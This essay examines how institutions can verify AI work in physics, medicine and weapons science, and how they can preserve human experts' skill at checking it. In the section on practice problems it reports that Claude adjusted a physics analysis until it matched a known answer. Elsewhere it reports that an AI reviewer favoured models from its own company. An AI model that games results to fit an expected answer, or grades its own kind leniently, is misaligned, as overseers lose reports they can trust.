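Other fields find out too late whether the AI was right. If a drug causes cancer ten years after treatment, regulators will eventually learn of it, but by then they will have replaced their drug-assessment AI several times. The decisive test is sometimes forbidden, as with nuclear weapons. Even a quick, inexpensive measurement has to be interpreted correctly. The robot laboratory A-Lab took X-ray measurements of everything it made, but its software still mistook known compounds for new ones.

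### An AI that corrected the experts

Where neither a proof nor a measurement is available, scientists can ask another AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and other physicists much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3.

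The physicists had first marked several more of the AI's answers as wrong. When they looked again, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and in every one of these cases its answer was right.

This is some of the best evidence that AI can check scientific work. GPT-6 Astra exposed errors that specialists had made in their own fields, for the price of a coffee. An institution could afford to have an AI redo every calculation of this kind, which it could never do with people. Redoing an expert's work with AI is most useful when the two answers differ, because the difference shows where to look. In this case the experts then worked out which answer was right. The comparison could not have revealed a mistake that an expert and the AI had both made, because their answers would have matched.

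A calculation with a definite answer also comes late in a research project. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole projects, using 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. Each agent received the kind of brief a senior scientist might give at the start of a project, then had to read the literature, choose a method, produce numerical results and write a paper. Each agent made 168 attempts, three at each task.

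| | TheoPhysEval: correct answers | FrontierPhysics: correct numbers | FrontierPhysics: passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 39% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 46% | 27% |

An attempt passed only if it got the right numbers and met every other requirement that the task's author considered essential to its scientific validity. Claude Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 77 attempts, but 31 of those failed on some other requirement, and someone who checked only the numbers would have approved them.

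You and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra seldom failed because it lacked physics knowledge. In 48 percent of its failures it did not reason rigorously enough, and in 34 percent it lacked the intuition to see what mattered, such as which source of error in an experiment was largest. A failure could count in both categories. Rigor and intuition are the abilities an expert checker would contribute.

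The grading suggests that AI reviewers can do much of the reading for scarce experts if the experts first say what to look for. Each physicist listed what a sound answer had to contain, and an AI reviewer applied these criteria to more than 4,000 attempts. When experts checked GPT-6 Astra's 168 attempts by hand, they found that the grading had wrongly failed nine. The physicists could write the criteria because they had already done the research, which nobody has done for a new problem.

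### Diagnosing the hardest cases

In medicine, AI can now outperform the doctors who might be asked to check it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. The 304 hardest cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

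| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

The figure for doctors without reference materials comes from Park (2026), writing for the South Korean site iNews24. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors scored 47 percent.

Suppose a generalist is equally likely to get a very hard case right whether or not the AI does. Out of 100 cases, only the AI would be right in about 53 (0.83 × 0.64) and only the doctor in about 6 (0.17 × 0.36). A doctor who overruled the AI whenever they disagreed would replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one about nine times as often as the reverse. These doctors would be poor checkers of the AI's diagnoses even if they had kept up their skills.

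The comparison favors the AI in one respect because, as Park notes, hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or a team, and the study included neither. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation cannot establish whether patients would be better off. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital that should be more informative. Published cases also differ from ordinary ones because somebody eventually found the answer, which allowed the researchers to score them.

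The AI was still wrong in 17 percent of the hard cases. A specialist might catch some of those errors, and a laboratory test might catch others.

### When checkers make the same mistake

Adding a second AI helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors, together they miss 1 percent when their misses are unrelated (0.1 × 0.1), but still 10 percent when they always miss the same errors.

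Reality probably lies in between. Suppose every AI misses the same 4 percent of errors, perhaps because the literature they all learned from contains them. Each checker also independently misses about 6 percent of the other errors, so it misses about 10 percent overall.

| Number of checkers | Errors missed by all, if unrelated | If 4% are invisible to every AI | If they always miss the same errors |
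|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 4.0% | 10% |

In the middle column, the second checker is well worth having, but the third barely helps and the fifth is useless. An institution that assumed the checkers missed errors independently would expect five of them to let through one error in 100,000, when they would actually let through one in 25.

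Measurements suggest that models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one widely used set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models that chose at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, which weakens the case for having the best models check one another. However, multiple-choice questions are very different from scientific analysis, and models may agree partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

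*TheoPhysEval* (2026) provides a small measurement of whether AI systems miss the same problems. With web search, GPT-6 Astra missed one problem and Claude Opus 5.5 missed four. If their misses were unrelated, the chance that Opus would also miss Astra's problem would be only 8 percent, but all five systems in the study missed it. The problem was unusual because its wording was slightly imprecise and the solver had to guess the intent behind it, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary calculations.

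Another, more typical problem in the set was posed in four dimensions, while the most relevant published paper had worked in five. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 both used the paper's formulas without adapting them, so they might have agreed on a wrong method if one had checked the other. The two strongest systems got the problem right, so a better checker would have caught the mistake. Shared errors of this kind may become rarer as models improve, even if the errors that remain are more alike across models.

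AI reviewers may also be biased towards work that resembles their own. In a study by You et al., an OpenAI model did most of the grading, and Claude Opus 5.5 repeated part of it. The two reviewers agreed on almost all of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, but Opus was more lenient towards attempts by other Claude models. An institution that has one company's model do the research should probably have another company's model review it.

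A single model can sometimes catch its own errors, but it may miss errors it is able to find unless something prompts it to check. In Microsoft's system, one model plays the roles of five doctors, one of whom has to find evidence against the diagnosis the others favour. The Chinese technology site DoNews (2026) describes a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and had bleeding gums. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, concentrated on nerve problems and never found the cause. Microsoft's system identified scurvy as a possible cause because the patient had had stomach surgery and ate little fruit, and it ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed the diagnosis.

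The panel seems to matter less than the model behind it. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, OpenAI's o3 was correct 78.6 percent of the time alone and 85.5 percent when run as Microsoft's panel, with slightly less spent on tests. The panel's internal debate removed about a third of the errors o3 made alone.

You et al. use the term "circular self-verification" for a failure in which an agent makes a false assumption and then tests its result with a method that depends on the same assumption. For instance, an agent with the wrong formula for friction may check its answer with a simulation that uses that formula. The two results agree, and the agent becomes more confident. An outside checker can catch the error only if it does not share the assumption, so a different method or a new measurement may be more useful than another AI model.

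An institution can measure how often two AI checkers miss the same errors in its own work. If it plants 100 errors in old analyses and each checker misses ten, it can count how many both missed. One shared miss would suggest that the checkers are close to independent, while eight would suggest that the second adds little. But people can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of, and the checkers may share a blind spot for other kinds.

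### Which tasks still need experts

How far an institution can do without expert checkers depends on which substitutes its work allows. Even if a substitute can check each new result without experts, experts may still have to set it up by vetting a definition or deciding what to measure.

| Task | Best substitute | What it can miss | Still depends on expert judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem with a well-vetted statement | Proof checker | Almost nothing | No |
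| Proving a theorem that needs new definitions | Proof checker | A statement that does not say what was meant | Partly |
| Forecasting ordinary weather | Daily measurements | Little | No |
| Forecasting an unprecedented storm | Measurements of weaker storms | Failure outside past conditions | **Yes** |
| Doing a well-defined physics calculation | A second AI, preferably with another method | Errors that both make | Partly |
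| Running a whole research project | AI reviewers with criteria from experts | Problems that the criteria do not mention | **Yes** |
| Diagnosing a difficult patient | Laboratory tests and a second AI | Diseases that nobody tests for | Partly |
| Identifying a new material | X-ray measurements and databases | Known compounds under another description | Partly |
| Approving a drug | Clinical trials | Rare or delayed harm | **Yes** |
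| Assessing an ageing nuclear weapon | Inspections, old test results and a rival team | Flaws that only a nuclear test would reveal | **Yes** |

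## What keeps human checking skills alive?

When only human experts can check AI's work, an institution has to keep them able to find errors while AI does most of the work. It can have them sometimes work without AI, change how they use it, train them on problems with known answers, and test them. Airlines and nuclear power plants have long used such measures because their staff must be ready to act when a machine fails.

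### Regular work without the machine

Airline pilots get little practice at flying by hand. At three large airlines, they did it for less than five minutes per flight on average, according to *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from the regional safety group RASG-PA. *Flightpath Management* (2022), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), encourages airlines to let pilots occasionally hand-fly entire departures and arrivals, and potentially a whole flight. The captain decides when it is safe, based on factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

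The FAA also warns that familiar exercises may not reveal a pilot's true skill, and recommends adding unexpected ones. In accident and incident reports, it sees a pattern of manual-flying errors that stem from weak thinking skills. Scientists should therefore practice judging whether an analysis makes sense as well as doing the algebra.

The European regulator is more cautious about pilots practising manual flying with passengers on board. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots should do this, and to use flight data to weigh the benefits against any loss of precision.

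Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots in which recent practice predicted performance on a hand-flown approach better than total experience did. This suggests that experienced pilots still need to practice, although pilots who fly well by hand may also choose to do it more often. In 2013, the FAA began urging airlines to allow more manual flying, but it is unclear whether this changed anything. In 2016, a government auditor found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

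The federal regulations in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* require US nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, about a tenth of a full-time job. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse emergencies such as a loss of coolant, which they can do in a simulator. These rehearsals are a better model for checking AI than the required shifts, because an ordinary shift may contain no fault to find.

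Similar proposals exist for people who work with AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests giving people some tasks that AI would otherwise do, purely to maintain their skills, and Hümmer and colleagues recommend alternating assisted and unassisted work, with feedback. Neither paper tested whether its proposal works.

The extra time needed for unaided practice depends on how much time AI saves. Suppose an analysis takes ten hours without AI and two hours with it. Ten analyses take 20 hours with AI, or 28 if scientists do one of them unaided. That is 40 percent more time, though still far less than the 100 hours they would need without AI. If AI cuts each analysis to half an hour, the same amount of practice raises the total from 5 hours to 14.5, almost three times as much. As AI gets faster, practice will look more wasteful to managers, even though an unaided analysis still takes ten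 hours.

### Answering first

Reviewers can also record their own answer before they see the AI's. In the British breast-screening study, readers with AI prompts overlooked cancers that they could often find without them. A reader who had marked a cancer before seeing the prompts would have to delete the mark to miss it.

Gan and Gan cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce people's overreliance on AI. These functions make people think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. The finding concerns how people use advice, so it does not show that answering first preserves skill over the years. People can also abandon a correct answer, as the trainee radiologists did when they changed their plans for patients to follow a wrong AI estimate. An institution could require a written reason for every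 change. It could also keep the first answers as a record of its reviewers' unaided judgment, and score them whenever the correct answer became known.

Working out a full answer independently takes as long as doing the work without AI, so scientists would lose most of the speed that AI offers. They could instead write down only the rough size of the result they expect and how it should change when the inputs change, as Los Alamos teaches in its TITANS course.

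Interfaces that prompt reflection take less time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests asking experts for a detailed rationale or a pre-mortem (an account of how the decision might fail). *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) lists interfaces that discourage hasty approval among its measures against overreliance and loss of skill. Richardson and colleagues recommend that the assistant leave attempting and revising to the person.

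No trials have tested these proposals, and a busy reviewer could easily get around the first two by pasting in a stock reason or having an AI write one. A prompt is harder to evade if someone can check the answer. For example, the reviewer might have to predict which result would change most if a particular assumption were wrong, and running the calculation would then show whether the prediction was right.

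### Practising on problems with known answers

Staff can practise by reproducing a result that the institution already knows is right, which doesn't affect any current decision. They quickly find out whether they succeeded, which is rarely possible in AI-assisted work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They add that each profession would have to check whether such exercises cover the variety of cases in its routine work.

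Trainees who know the expected answer may adjust their analysis until it matches, as Claude did when it wrote Schwartz's physics paper. A supervisor can prevent this by withholding the answer until the trainee has committed to a result and an uncertainty estimate. Someone also has to make sure the trainee works alone, which was difficult even in Shen and Tamkin's short experiment.

Reproducing a result does little to teach people which question to ask. A full practice project does more, because a team has to design something, predict how it will perform, build it and test it. Beginners work beside experts, and the test shows where the team's predictions were wrong. Such projects are expensive, and a scientist may do only a few in a career. Faster manufacturing could make them more common. A laboratory could run a project like Aires Tide, the AI-designed test vehicle, for training and have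 its engineers do part of the design without AI. At a weapons laboratory, though, the project could not include a nuclear explosion, so it would not test the hardest judgment.

### Measuring skill with planted errors

An institution can test whether these measures work by planting errors in analyses it has otherwise verified and counting how many its reviewers find. A perfect score is stronger evidence when more errors were planted. A team that misses 5 percent of errors has only a 4.8 percent chance of catching all 59 in a test (0.95 to the 59th power). So if a team does catch all 59, the institution can be 95 percent confident that the team misses fewer than about 5 percent of errors of that kind. The institution would need many more planted errors to support a stronger claim, or to support the same claim if the team missed one.

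| Claim, with 95% confidence | Errors needed if the team catches all | Errors needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Misses fewer than 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 |

The test also needs sound analyses, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Gan and Gan use a standard score from signal detection theory that allows for this:

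d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who catches 50 percent of errors and rejects 5 percent of sound work scores about 1.64. A reviewer who catches 79 percent of errors and rejects 20 percent of sound work gets about the same score. The two are equally good at telling good work from bad, but the second objects more readily.

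With 100 flawed and 100 sound analyses, the score has a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches half of the errors from one who catches 90 percent with the same false alarm rate, but not to detect a small decline from one year to the next. At half a day per analysis, the test would take one person 100 working days, so a small team would have to spread it over several years or pool its members' results.

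*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a small test of this sort. Eight machine-learning researchers had up to an hour each to find errors in an AI-written paper that the experimenters had deliberately corrupted. Four could question an AI audit tool, and four worked without AI. With groups that small, only a very large difference between them would be convincing.

Planted errors may not resemble real ones, which is the weakness of the method. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different kinds of errors, and nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. But if people also find omissions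 harder to notice, a test with only inserted mistakes would overstate their checking skills.

Suppose a team misses 2 percent of inserted mistakes and 60 percent of omissions, and one real error in ten is an omission. The team would probably miss only about 2 percent of the errors on a test without omissions, but it would miss 7.8 percent of real errors (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60). Institutions can make the test more realistic by reusing errors that they, or others in their field, discovered late. People search harder when they expect a test, so institutions can also slip test cases into ordinary work, as long as someone keeps a list of the errors and removes them before anyone acts on them.

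### How many experts to keep, and who pays

Newcomers cannot help until they have trained, so an institution that may suddenly need its experts must start with enough of them to cover departures in the meantime. Gan and Gan give a formula for this reserve, which can be applied to headcount. An institution that needs K experts, keeps a share q of its experts each year and takes L years to train a new one must start with K ÷ q^(L−1) experts. If it needs 20, loses 4 percent a year and takes ten years to train a replacement, it must start with 29. People already partway through training reduce that number, so steady recruitment is an alternative to a large reserve.

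A total headcount can hide a shortage in one role. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to the AI conference ICLR rose by about 60 percent and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32 percent, so the average load rose from 11.6 submissions per chair to 14.1. A laboratory might likewise have many people who can check a calculation but few who can decide between two conflicting ones.

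Institutions will tend to keep too few experts if others suffer most of the harm from errors. In one of Gan and Gan's illustrations, an organisation that bears all the harm keeps enough skill to detect 50 percent of errors when its automated checker fails, while one that bears 30 percent of the harm keeps enough to detect only 23 percent. A minimum standard could instead require the organisation to be able to detect, say, half of all errors unaided. In the model, this adds nothing to the costs of a fully accountable organisation with a mediocre checker, and about 15 percent to the costs of one with an excellent checker. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies well to drug regulators and weapons laboratories, whose worst mistakes would harm the public.

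Licences require nuclear plants to give their operators practice. At a government laboratory, practice competes for money with more urgent work, as it did when NNSA halted its Fogbank pilot plant. A separate budget that managers cannot divert would protect rarely used skills better. Since the public benefits, public funding is reasonable.

Some institutions need only a few people ready to take over, because their decisions can wait until the automated checker is working again or because a second check remains available. Reviewers can also be stricter during an interruption, which lets them catch more errors with the same skill but holds up more sound work.

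### What the rules require

Binding rules on keeping skills are strongest where people operate machines. Those written specifically for AI are newer and vaguer.

| Who must act | What the rule or guidance asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | Regular shifts, a yearly test and emergency rehearsals | Yes |
| US airline pilots | Three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, and training in set manoeuvres by hand | Yes |
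| US airlines | Hand-flying on ordinary flights (FAA, 2022) | No |
| European airlines | Hand-flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights (EASA, 2025) | No |
| Organisations using high-risk AI in the EU | Competent and trained people to oversee it | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Providers and users of AI in the EU | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Yes, but without a required level |

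The last two rows come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act's AI literacy duty previously required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now requires them only to support the development of that understanding, and adds that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones.

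The amendments kept the duty to appoint competent overseers but postponed it, along with the other obligations for high-risk systems. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by safety laws. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority". Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not say how people should keep that competence once AI does the routine work. The Act also exempts AI made solely for scientific research or used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a weapons laboratory even in Europe.

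Organisations may find it easy to comply on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says teams often assume an organisational chart proves competent oversight. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two better approaches. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether overseers have learned about their tendency to trust AI too much, or could test whether they detect and overrule wrong outputs. Testing is more expensive but much more informative, since even the doctors with AI training in the Pakistani trial did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

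In medicine, *AI as Teammate* (2026) proposes restoring the practice that AI has displaced and calls this remedy straightforward in principle, but nobody is required to follow the proposal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is revising its rules for fuel facilities and plans to ask for comments on operator qualification, among other things, according to ANS's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs*. These rules are separate from the reactor operator rules described above.

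### Is the practice worth its cost today?

Practicing without AI can harm the people who depend on that day's work. Microsoft's system diagnosed very hard cases better than generalist doctors did. If a hospital with such a system made its doctors work alone to keep them in practice, it would treat some patients worse now to protect others from a failure that might never happen.

Much of this harm is avoidable. Doctors can practise on old cases, or commit to an answer and then see the AI's before anyone acts. Pilots can use simulators. These exercises take time but preserve the accuracy of AI-assisted decisions. However, a regulator whose reviewers spend a day a week on exercises will approve good drugs later unless it hires more people.

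The skills might also survive without special practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that there is little field evidence of skill loss. An institution that is unsure can begin by testing its staff with planted errors, and add practice where scores are poor or falling. This is sensible when retraining takes weeks. When it takes ten years, as with weapons designers, it would be a mistake to wait for a clear decline before funding some regular unaided work.
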